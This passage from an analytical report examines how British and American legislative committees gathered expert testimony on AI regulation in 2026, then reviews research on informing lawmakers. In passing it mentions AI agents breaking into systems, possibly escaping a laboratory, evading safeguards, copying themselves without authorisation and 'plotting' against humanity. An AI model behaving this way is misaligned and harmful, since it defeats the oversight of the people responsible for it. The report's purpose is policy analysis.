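| Main recommendations | A single AI Bill, with bans on some uses and prior approval for high-risk ones | Targeted laws, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, an international convention |

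The human rights committee's examples of human rights risks included sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline, and facial recognition in public places. It found that British law applies mainly to whoever uses an AI system, and that large developers can pass liability on to customers who know less about the risks. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), bans might cover subliminal techniques and some kinds of profiling, with a public consultation on the details.

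The business committee was more concerned with what happens inside the companies that build frontier models. It wanted controls on models that developers use only internally, evidence of safety before release, and stronger safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled afterwards.

The two sets of proposals would therefore mostly cover different cases. Software that wrongly marks Black prisoners as dangerous may not use a frontier model. In the Hugging Face break-in, no official or employer was using AI to make a decision about anyone.

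Both committees complained that the AI Security Institute has no statutory powers and relies on companies to cooperate. Either committee could have learned this by looking up the law, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation by two panels of experts.

### The session of 13 October

*AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's official listing for the session, shows three panels starting an hour apart. Kokotajlo was on the first with three other researchers. They were Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI and had counted American state AI bills in 2025; Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute; and Aengus Lynch, presumably the former Anthropic employee whom the committee mentioned afterwards. *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) had reported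 that the committee had invited another former Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, but he was not on the list.

Kokotajlo told MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said he had felt pressure at OpenAI to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler described resistance within OpenAI to calling its technology dangerous. He acknowledged that the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024.

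Former employees can reveal what managers discouraged, which a company has little reason to volunteer. But both men had left OpenAI about two years earlier, and Adler's caveat applies to Kokotajlo too. Koopman also reports that one former OpenAI researcher told the committee about an Anthropic employee who considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. MPs heard that figure second-hand, and it means little without a definition of plotting and a time period.

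The companies' panel came next, with Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta. At least three of them ran policy teams, and none had a title suggesting that they train or test models. They could say which rules their companies would accept but were less well placed to dispute a researcher's account of how the models behave.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee immediately put the first panel's evidence to the companies, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This fixed an obvious weakness of Hawley's hearing. The companies could answer their critics, but the critics had finished before the companies spoke, so they could not reply. The third panel included the AI Security Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, who could have corrected a misleading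 answer about testing. But he had a reason to be tactful, because he needed the companies' goodwill to keep his access to their models.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published some likely questions three weeks earlier, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). It asked whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, whether they accepted compulsory incident reports, and what would stop competition from eroding safety. This gave the companies time to prepare, but made it harder for them to claim at the hearing that they needed to check an answer. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said afterwards that MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules. That suggests the companies disagreed, though he did not say in his statement which of them accepted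 which rule. The conclusion also suited Byrne, who wanted Parliament to write the rules.

### What Anthropic conceded and what it withheld

Anthropic later gave Byrne clearer answers in writing. METR had investigated how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, and on 27 November Byrne asked Anthropic why parts of the published report were missing. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*.

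Anthropic broadly agreed with METR that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of this acceleration came from using AI to do the research. Developers have some commercial reason to advertise fast progress, so Anthropic's concession isn't wholly against its interest, but it still supports Kokotajlo's general picture of an industry that is speeding up.

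Anthropic refused to show the committee the full report, though it accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. It said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious, because a committee worried about the pace of AI would not want to publish instructions for speeding it up. But it doesn't explain why nobody in government could read the material in confidence. Select committees can formally demand documents, but they can do little to enforce the demand, especially against an American company. A regulator with a legal right of access would be in a better position, so the refusal is decent evidence for the business committee's complaint that nobody independently verifies safety claims.

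### Tracing one sentence through its footnote

The business committee wrote that frontier AI "is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". The footnote, "Q6–7; Q13; Q16; Q23", cites questions in oral evidence by number, without a date or any witness's name.

The footnote just before it also cites questions 6 and 7, but from a different session, on 14 April 2026. The Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called, questioned the computer scientists Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall about AI and work that day. The committee wrote out that session's title in the first footnote but gave no title in the second, so the second probably refers to 13 October, the first session of the new inquiry. Questions numbered that low would fall within the first hour, before the companies began to speak.

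If that is right, the committee based the sentence on four passages from a panel of worried researchers and cited no company or sceptic. It could also have drawn on *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing dated the day before the session, which described continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The lack of company citations matters less than it would if the companies had denied the claim, since Anthropic's chief executive had himself called in September for companies to "pace the frontier".

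Another footnote is confusing because it gives only question numbers. The committee cited questions 195 to 199 for the statement that AI could bring the UK significant benefits, but a single afternoon in October is unlikely to have reached question 195. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the record of a session on 8 July, question 195 is the first one put to three ministers, so the evidence for the benefits probably came from the Government. The Lords committee's 2024 report is much quicker to check because it names the person behind most claims.

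The business committee was also inconsistent about how certain it was. Two paragraphs after saying that AI *is* outpacing the management of its risks, it wrote that the risks "may outpace our ability to understand, monitor and mitigate" them. The AI Security Institute was even more cautious. In a letter of 29 November, it told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that it believed AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but that it remained "highly uncertain".

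Burnham read this out the next day to the Liaison Committee, which consists of select committee chairs (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). Byrne had just asked him about AI systems "that are advancing faster than our ability to keep them safe". The business committee and its chair had stated as fact something the Government's own testers treated as uncertain.

The two claims aren't quite the same, however. Managing the risks of AI includes protecting a hospital from hackers as well as keeping control of a model, and the evidence on hacking is stronger. Burnham confirmed that attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions on 27 November. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from victims learning to recognise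 AI's involvement, but probably not all of it. These figures came too late for the committee, which had agreed its report on 10 November.

The committee was no more careful with the benefits of AI. It quoted an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity. It gave only the upper end in pounds, as up to £38 billion in extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The same arithmetic at the lower end gives about £12 billion and £120 billion. McGrath and Reynolds had used an upper limit in a similar way in Australia, but to argue against a broad AI law. The committee linked safety rules to prosperity through public trust, but the OECD range does not measure how much growth depends on that trust.

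### Two of the ten gaps

The business committee's earlier drafts are private, so the list of questions it published on 22 September is the best guide to what it already had in mind.

The sixth gap is the lack of compulsory incident reporting. The committee had asked about this in September, in a question that listed deceptive behaviour, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised copying and signs that human control was failing. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had raised it even earlier. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked the AI minister what reporting rules applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. California's SB 53 also already required incident reports. The idea therefore can't have come from the October witnesses, though they may have strengthened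 the case for it.

They might have helped with the definition, which is the hard part. The list in the committee's question would cover many more near misses than California's law does, and a developer might see dozens of them in a week of testing. A useful law has to specify which ones a regulator needs to know about.

The tenth gap, weak protection for whistleblowers, is more likely to reflect the testimony's influence. It was not among the published questions, and Kokotajlo and Adler both testified about pressure on staff to play down danger. But Kokotajlo had signed a public letter in June 2024 asking AI companies to let employees raise concerns, and both of Wiener's California bills had included whistleblower protections. The idea was already familiar, so the testimony doesn't clearly pass the test.

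The testimony also does not fully fit the recommendation, because whistleblower laws mainly protect people from punishment for disclosing wrongdoing. An employee whose manager asks for a milder word in a blog post has not disclosed anything, and may not have seen anything illegal. To help that employee, Parliament would have to give staff a way to take safety concerns directly to a regulator or the AI Security Institute, and say which concerns qualify.

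### Whether the remit chose the witnesses

The differences between the two committees' reports roughly match the differences between their witness lists. The witnesses may have shaped the conclusions, or each committee may have invited people who could speak to a subject it had already chosen.

The human rights committee's remit set its subject before it heard any evidence. Still, some of its conclusions resemble what it heard. In October 2025 Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told members that AI was regulated in the UK "only incidentally and not well", and that very few rules applied to developing, hosting or selling it. The committee reached much the same view of the law. But the institute had been making this argument in print since 2023, so the members and their staff may well have known it already.

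The committee also did more than repeat its witnesses. In February 2026, regulators told it that money was their main difficulty and that new legal powers alone would not be enough (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). The committee nevertheless recommended another body, although at least 13 regulators already had some responsibility for AI. A single regulator would give people one place to complain, which would help someone who can't tell whether a rejected job application is a matter for the data protection regulator or the equality regulator. It would also compete with existing regulators for the same scarce technical staff.

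The committee's special adviser, Karen Yeung, may also have influenced the report, although she was not a witness. Yeung is a professor at the University of Birmingham who works on law, ethics and computing. An adviser can comment on the evidence and the argument throughout an inquiry, whereas a witness usually appears once. Tracing claims through transcripts would miss anything she contributed.

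Timing explains part of the difference. The Joint Committee on Human Rights noted that there had been many high-profile developments since it stopped taking evidence. It had little chance to examine the summer's rogue agents, even though a model that breaks into a public database threatens privacy.

The business committee's own record is a better test. From April to July 2026, its inquiry into AI and work heard from academics and ministers. In October the committee turned to safety and heard from former AI company staff. Byrne was the chair throughout, and six of the seven members who attended on 8 July were still on the committee in November. The committee's remit had grown, because in July Burnham's new government abolished the science department and gave part of its work to the business department, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government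 changes* (2026). But having to scrutinise the department's AI policy did not require the committee to invite Kokotajlo rather than, for example, a start-up founder.

Most likely, the remit allowed the committee to take up the subject, and Byrne and his colleagues then chose a question and invited witnesses who could address it. They published the question before anyone answered it. If the two committees had swapped witnesses, the human rights committee would probably still have written mostly about discrimination and redress, though it might have said more about what developers do before release.

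### Whether to wait for the G20

The Government had not committed to an AI bill by early December 2026. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the Government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, by Byrne's account, senior officials admitted to his committee that ministers had still not decided how or when to act. Narayan did share the committees' starting point, having told the human rights committee in February that the UK could benefit from AI only if people adopted it with trust.

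On 30 November Burnham set out four principles for the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. They were that people must be able to control AI, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must check developers' safety work, and AI should be a force for good. He indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

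Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, wrote that his committee's report had set out many of these principles a fortnight earlier. The report called for incident reporting and independent verification, but so had American bills and several witnesses in Washington. Burnham's most distinctive suggestion was that the experts might be embedded in AI companies, which Hobbhahn had asked the US Senate for in September. Burnham credited the AI Security Institute, other leaders and private conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic. The report therefore does little to explain where the principles came from.

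Unlike the October session, those conversations left no public record, and Anthropic was well placed to be heard in them. Lord Booth-Smith, who represented the company before the committee, had been Rishi Sunak's Downing Street chief of staff. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the Prime Minister and still chair of a public research funder, had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic. Burnham said some people in the industry had told him that intervention was needed. Even if they were sincere, they would prefer some interventions to others.

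The business committee supplied part of a reasonable case for seeking international agreement first. Most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies outside the UK's jurisdiction, so a British law could not stop a laboratory in California from training a dangerous one. Open-weight models are also hard to control once they are public. If the UK passed a law, companies might launch products late there, as OpenAI has done in Europe. Some companies now give the AI Security Institute more access than a law would require, and they might reduce it to the legal minimum. As G20 host, the UK may also find it harder to broker a compromise among members if it has already fixed its own rules.

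The committees wanted international agreement as well as legislation. The business committee listed a convention as one of five approaches and warned that each had limits if pursued alone. It also asked for evidence on how to secure a convention in 2027. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, said people needed protection now.

This is the stronger position on the harms that Sobel's committee emphasised. The UK doesn't need China's consent to decide how its prisons profile inmates or how its police scan faces. Even with an agreement, the UK would need a statute, because a treaty changes people's rights in the UK only when Parliament gives effect to it. The UK signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in 2024, and the committee still found British law inadequate two years later.

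The case for waiting is stronger for the dangers that worried Byrne's committee. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in the UK, but that would not contain an agent that escapes from a laboratory abroad or stop a hacker who has downloaded a Chinese model. Delay has drawbacks here too, because the G20 is unlikely to agree on anything before late 2027, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic, at least, is speeding up. A law giving the AI Security Institute access to models and incident reports would be useful with or without a treaty, and the UK could offer it to the G20 as an example.

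The Government's reply to the business committee is due in mid-January 2027 under the usual two-month convention. It is too early to tell whether either report will change the law.

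## Whether any way of taking testimony improves laws

If Parliament passes the AI law that both British committees want, that won't show that either committee took evidence well. Excellent hearings don't guarantee a good law, and lawmakers can pass a good law without holding any. To find out whether a way of taking testimony helps, researchers would have to measure policy quality, meaning how well a law does by a stated test, and compare laws made with and without that practice. Nobody seems to have published such a study for AI laws. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on politicians, from courts and from research on how people understand probabilities.

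### What a better law would look like

An early AI law shows how hard it is to measure a law's quality. In 2019 Illinois required employers to notify job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review interview videos. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that the bill passed its House committee with no debate and no witnesses. Testimony to that committee therefore can't explain any success the law has had.

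Whether the law worked depends on what it was meant to do. If the aim was to inform applicants, researchers could ask applicants what employers had told them and compare the answers with those from a state without such a law. If it was to make hiring fairer, researchers would have to look at whom employers hired. A law could easily inform applicants without making hiring fairer. An Illinois representative argued that notices might even give employers cover for using AI systems that discriminate.

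Counting later corrections is easier, but the count is hard to interpret. In 2021 Illinois added a requirement that employers report applicants' race and ethnicity if they rely only on AI to choose whom to interview in person. Legislators may have been repairing a weak law or taking the next step in a cautious plan. Whether a law survives in court is clearer, but people have little reason to sue over a law that requires almost nothing. A good study would use several tests, choose them before looking at the results, and count the cost of compliance.

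Enactment, citation and witness satisfaction are much easier to record than whether testimony improved a law, but they are poor substitutes for it. Enactment mostly shows that a bill had the votes, and in California the governor signed a bill that required less of companies than the one he had vetoed. A citation shows that the testimony was useful to whoever wrote the report, perhaps only as support for a decision they had already made. The Lords committee once cited Stuart Russell's call for stricter safety rules to support a turn towards innovation. A witness may be satisfied because the members were polite or because the bill suits the witness's employer.

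There are also few laws to compare. Jacobson and colleagues found only five cases in which US states enacted AI regulation between 2019 and 2022. States have passed many more laws since then, but they cover different subjects and most are too recent to judge. A legislature could partly address this by, for example, holding technical briefings on randomly chosen bills, then asking reviewers who don't know which bills those were to look for drafting errors. Researchers have done the first half of this by randomly assigning information to politicians and recording what they did next.

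### Three experiments on informing politicians

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, two researchers at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, an experiment they describe in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others received neutral facts and a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about ethics and one about economic and international competition. The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on a link or signed up for or attended a webinar.

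Offices that received expert information engaged 28% more than the control group, and offices that received a story engaged 34% more. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective, so the gap isn't evidence that stories work better than expert information. The result does suggest that the parents at Hawley's chatbot hearing would have had no trouble getting senators' attention on a technical subject. But a click doesn't show that anyone understood AI better or changed their mind about a bill. The emails also came without a rebuttal, whereas a witness who tells a moving story at a hearing may sit next to someone who disputes what it proves.

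Zelizer ran his experiment on real bills in 2015, when he was a doctoral student working as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and drew four at random for each of about 75 legislators. Each legislator got a short research report and about 15 minutes of discussion. Because he had drawn the bills at random, he could compare legislators' support for bills he had briefed them on with their support for the others.

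In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer reports that the briefings raised cosponsorship, a public declaration of support for a bill, by 60% over the usual rate. That rate was evidently low, since he said in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that talking to 20 legislators convinced one to cosponsor a bill. When he repeated the experiment in 2016, support also rose among legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed, by about 60% as much as among those he briefed. If testimony spreads in the same way, it may influence members who didn't attend the hearing.

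One of Zelizer's results comes close to measuring the quality of legislation. When he gave legislators a critical briefing on a bill with a drafting flaw, they became less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it. A legislature that drops a badly drafted bill avoids a mistake, but this was only one bill, and it helped that the briefing was correct.

The other results are less encouraging. The briefings persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but not those who were unlikely to, which increased polarisation. Information also couldn't solve funding problems. One popular proposal, on scholarships for students training as military officers, failed because it would have cost perhaps half a million dollars. The study used veterans' bills, which few politicians want to oppose, and a caucus's own staff member gave the briefings in private. Zelizer's design can't show how members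 at an AI hearing choose between experts who contradict each other.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured what politicians did after hearing about research. Working with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which held a convention for mayors in 2016, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at random to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their municipalities were sending the letters. In the control group 32% were, and attending the session raised the figure by 10 percentage points. Because most of the invited mayors skipped the session, being invited probably raised it by only about four points on average.

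In this case adoption is a reasonable measure of quality, because earlier trials had already shown that the letters worked. Lawmakers considering AI rarely have a tested policy to adopt. Nobody had studied a ban on AI companions for minors when senators proposed one, so passing the ban would not show whether it protects children.

Hjort and colleagues also consider whether something other than the research persuaded the mayors. The session might have told some of them that such letters existed, or reminded them that collecting taxes mattered. A reminder is the less likely explanation, since attendance didn't increase the use of financial incentives for paying, another common policy. But they concede that a plain recommendation with no research behind it might have worked just as well. The same doubt applies to hearings, where a member may follow an expert's advice without weighing the evidence.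 A US senator also needs dozens of colleagues to pass a law, while a Brazilian mayor can order the letters more or less alone.

In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials could give up lottery tickets to learn the results of studies of programmes for young children. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They valued large studies more than small ones and gave them more weight, but they didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. About a quarter didn't change their beliefs at all. This suggests that many politicians can make sensible use of a sample size if a witness gives one, though Robbie Torney didn't give one in his statement on Meta AI.

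### Academics and the early agreement on AI

Jacobson and colleagues come closest to connecting testimony with AI laws, but they studied votes, not how well the laws worked. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They also studied four sets of debates on AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

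In the survey, 65% of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. When ranking whom to listen to, Republicans placed private companies much higher than Democrats did, and academics somewhat lower. But both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups on ethical and social issues, and third on security and economic competition. With only about 40 Democrats in the sample, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between the parties. Legislators who answer a university's survey may well also think better of academics than legislators who ignore it.

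Two Colorado bills seem to show academics reducing party conflict. In 2021, insurers and business groups testified against a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing, and civil rights and consumer groups testified for it. No academics appeared, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing, and some Republicans voted for it.

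The academics may have helped, but the bills differed in other ways. Insurers are well organised, and they united against the 2021 bill. In 2022 only two witnesses testified against the bill, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and the police were divided. Republicans may also be more willing to restrict a government's use of AI than a private company's. Since all six academics were on the same side, members got no practice in weighing one expert against another.

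In the Idaho case, testimony plausibly changed the bill's text. In 2019 legislators considered a bill on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. The bill at first required the software to be free of bias. At the committee hearing, a representative disputed that racial bias was a problem, and a lawyer speaking for defence attorneys called it theoretical and said the unfairness was in the existing bail system. The sponsor then dropped the requirement but kept a duty to make the software's documents public, and the bill passed unanimously.

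Whether the change improved the law depends on the test used to judge it. The change removed the clause that would have done the most for a defendant with an unfair score. But it was unclear whether anyone could certify that such software was free of bias, and if no one could, the clause would have protected nobody. The head of the American Bail Coalition, whose members sell bail insurance and could lose business to the software, had helped draft and amend the bill. He told the committee that transparency was its most important part.

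Jacobson and colleagues call some of this early agreement "pseudo-consensus". Democrats could accept a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans could accept it as a small burden that might prevent a larger one. In Illinois, both parties supported the 2019 notice rule, but a small group of Republicans opposed the 2021 requirement to report race. Agreement also narrowed as legislators connected AI with older disputes, such as racial justice, and as developers' lobbying became better organised. The case studies cover only laws that passed, so they can't show how often academics testified for a bill that failed.

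### Technical staff inside the legislature

Congress had its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which wrote reports for committees until a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995. In-house experts can help before a hearing by finding suitable witnesses, and afterwards by checking their testimony. Ban and colleagues found that committees that lost such help called fewer outside researchers.

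Ban and colleagues compared two House committees that had used the OTA heavily with the other House committees. Energy and Commerce and the Science Committee had requested 55 OTA reports between 1990 and 1995, while the Small Business Committee, for example, had requested one. If abolishing the OTA mattered, the two heavy users should have changed more than the other committees after 1995. Ban and colleagues therefore subtracted the change in the other committees' share of research witnesses from the change in the heavy users' share over the same period. Researchers had made up about 7.3% of witnesses, and the estimated fall was at least 24% of that, or nearly two witnesses in every hundred. The fall lasted through the following Congresses.

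This method assumes that without the abolition, the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Their shares of research witnesses had not been moving apart in the three Congresses before 1995, which gives the assumption some support. But the same Republican majority also cut the committee staff who find and prepare witnesses. The comparison removes the effect of these cuts only if they affected both groups equally, and committees that deal with difficult technical subjects may be affected more by losing staff. Because the affected group has only two committees, a new chair with different interests could also produce much of the result.

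Ban and colleagues think the staff cuts help explain why committees couldn't replace what they had lost. If so, in-house experts and outside witnesses work better together than as substitutes. That reading is sensible, but the estimate covers who testified and doesn't show that the laws these committees wrote after 1995 were any worse.

An experiment on US government officials gives a better idea of what technical staff might do for a lawmaker. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked officials how much they valued programmes with different effects. When a programme achieved 10% more, officials valued it only about 3% more. Toma and Bell then tested two aids, one that showed programmes side by side and another that combined several features of a programme's impact into a single figure. With these aids, officials valued the same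 improvement about 5% more. Officials who reported more experience with evaluations were no more sensitive to impact, according to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, so experience doesn't seem to replace a good comparison.

Committee staff could do something similar with testimony. When members of Congress heard the €330,000 compliance figure in May 2025, a competent analyst could have taken a day to prepare a table showing the lower estimate, the kind of company each figure applied to and the yearly cost of upkeep.

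The main objection is political. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republican legislators were 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up government expertise in AI. An adviser whom one party distrusts may not persuade that party's members, and a majority can abolish the adviser's office, as happened with the OTA. Zelizer's briefings suggest a cheaper version, in which a staff member trusted by a bipartisan group explains what a bill does, but nobody has tested that on a subject as contested as AI.

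### Questioning opposed experts together

Courts have more experience than legislatures with experts who contradict each other. Some use concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing", in which opposing experts testify at the same time. In *Merton and the Hot Tub*, Edmond (2009) links the way Australian judges changed the rules for experts to their concern that experts were siding with whoever had hired them. The Federal Court of Australia's *Using the "Hot Tub"* reports that in a 1999 survey of Australian judges, 35% called bias the most serious problem with expert evidence and another 35% chose the way lawyers presented or tested it.

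Before a trial in England, the experts exchange reports, meet, and write a joint statement of where they agree, where they disagree and why. The court or the parties turn the disagreements into an agenda. At the hearing, the judge takes one topic at a time, puts the same question to each expert and may let them question each other. The lawyers can then ask about anything that wasn't covered. An expert who makes a weak point has to defend it immediately in front of another expert.

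*Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation Since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016) reports survey answers about the practice from 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 expert witnesses. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, ran the survey.

| Share who thought that hot-tubbing | Judges | Lawyers | Expert witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved the quality of expert evidence | 83% | 84% | 60% |
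| Helped the court settle disputes between experts | 100% | 94% | 71% |
| Saved time at the hearing | 100% | 56% | 73% |
| Saved the parties money | 33% | 28% | 45% |

The judges' figures come from very few people, since 83% must mean ten judges out of 12 at most. They also reflect only the opinions of those who chose to answer, and a judge who finds the evidence easier to follow may still reach the wrong decision. The expert witnesses were split almost evenly on whether the practice made experts more neutral, with 44% saying yes and 42% no. *Assessing concurrent expert evidence*, by Edmond, Ferguson and Ward, explains that the authorities nevertheless changed the court rules after the review to encourage judge-led hot-tubbing.

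Experiments have been less favourable. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) asked clinicians and advanced students to assess whether a defendant in a simulated case was criminally responsible. Some later testified separately, and others wrote a joint report and testified together. Experts for the prosecution rated the defendant as far more responsible than experts for the defence did, and testifying together did not narrow the gap. Only 48 of the 93 participants reached the testimony stage, so the study could have missed a small benefit, but there was no sign of a large one.

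Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018), in *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, presented an insanity case to 150 people from a jury pool. Hearing the experts together didn't improve participants' understanding of the testimony or change their verdicts, and their existing views about the insanity defence mattered more than the format. Legislators usually arrive with views on regulation, so they may be more like these jurors than like a judge.

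The method also has practical difficulties. A judge may study the case for days before leading the questions, while a member of the House has five minutes with each witness and probably another meeting to attend. An outspoken expert can dominate a shy one. The STEPS Centre, a British research centre that has assessed the method for use in policy, objects that the method doesn't address how the experts are chosen. In court each side picks its own expert, but in Congress the chair usually sends the invitations, so an exchange between two witnesses may leave out the view that most needed testing.

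The joint statement is probably the part most worth copying. An English judge called it "often one of the most valuable documents in the case", and it doesn't depend on how well members ask questions. It would have helped the MPs who heard AI companies and their critics on separate panels in October 2026. The Lords committee would also have had a better basis for a ten-year forecast if Phil Blunsom and Stuart Russell had written a page together on which abilities current models lacked and what evidence would change their minds. That page might have shown that they disagreed less than they seemed to in their opening answers.

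### Asking for probabilities in numbers

A numerical probability avoids the ambiguity of a phrase such as the Lords committee's "not likely". It also lets people check later whether events to which a forecaster gave a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

People understand numbers more consistently than words. *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities* reports an experiment in which 1,202 people read probabilities as words, numbers or both. Their interpretations matched the official meaning better with numbers or both than with words alone, and adding words to a number brought no further benefit. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) suggests that the negative terms climate scientists use for improbable outcomes, such as "unlikely", can also make readers suspect that the evidence is weak or that experts disagree.

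It is less clear that numbers make a witness more credible. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that numbers helped a forecaster's credibility when an event given a low probability happened anyway. Words did better when the low-probability forecast proved accurate, and the format made no difference for high probabilities. Words were clearer at conveying an implied recommendation, and numbers at conveying the probability. This may be why politicians like phrases such as "cannot be ruled out", which imply that a danger should be taken seriously without specifying how large it is.

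A number can make a guess look like a measurement. Daniel Kokotajlo's 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 was a guess, but "quite possibly by 2028" would have been one too, and nobody could have told from it how far his view moved afterwards. A number also needs a defined event and a date, which the 5% chance of AI "plotting" that MPs heard about lacked.

A careless listener can misstate a forecast even when it is given in numbers, as Blumenthal did with Dario Amodei's. A committee could reduce this problem by asking witnesses to write down the event, the date, the probability and their main reason, and printing their answers unchanged in its report. None of these experiments tested whether this procedure would lead to a better law.

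### Disclosing interests

Disclosure is supposed to help members decide how far to discount what a witness says. A member who knows that a witness's proposal would bring work to that witness's organisation, as Marius Hobbhahn's would, has a reason to get a second opinion. Adding research money from private companies to what House witnesses must already disclose would take very little effort.

There seems to be no good study of whether disclosure changes what lawmakers conclude, let alone whether it improves laws. The experiment by Perillo and colleagues gives an indirect reason to doubt that it does. Experts whose existing attitudes favoured the prosecution or the defence still leaned that way after studying the case. A form that lists grants and directorships would not reveal that kind of bias. Some of the sharpest disagreements about AI, such as whether to worry more about present or future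 harms, are between academics whose finances may look much the same.

Disclosure can also lead members to ignore good evidence. Companies know things about their own models that nobody else does, and Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 was useful despite the company's obvious interest in the bill. It would help more if witnesses had to say which of their claims an outsider could check.

### Following up recommendations

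A committee could return to its recommendations after a year or two, ask what the government did with each, and publish the answers. Ministers would then find it harder to accept a proposal and do nothing about it. Members, who rarely have reason to check their predictions, would also learn which ones had been wrong.

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether such tracking works. The closest example is Hjort and colleagues' return to the Brazilian municipalities, which shows that following up is feasible. They reached at least one official in 81% of the places they had studied. Their question, whether the municipality was sending reminder letters, was easier to answer clearly than a question about AI regulation would be, because a government can always claim to be keeping regulation under review.

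Counting acceptances could lead committees to recommend whatever ministers were already planning, because that would raise their success rate. Like counting enacted bills, it also doesn't show whether a measure achieved its purpose. A committee would have to check that separately, which depends on the government collecting the data, and ministers may not be eager to do so. Briscese and List showed policymakers a field experiment in which a widely used programme did not work. The policymakers had been too optimistic about the programme and lowered their opinion of it, but they also became less keen on running experiments.
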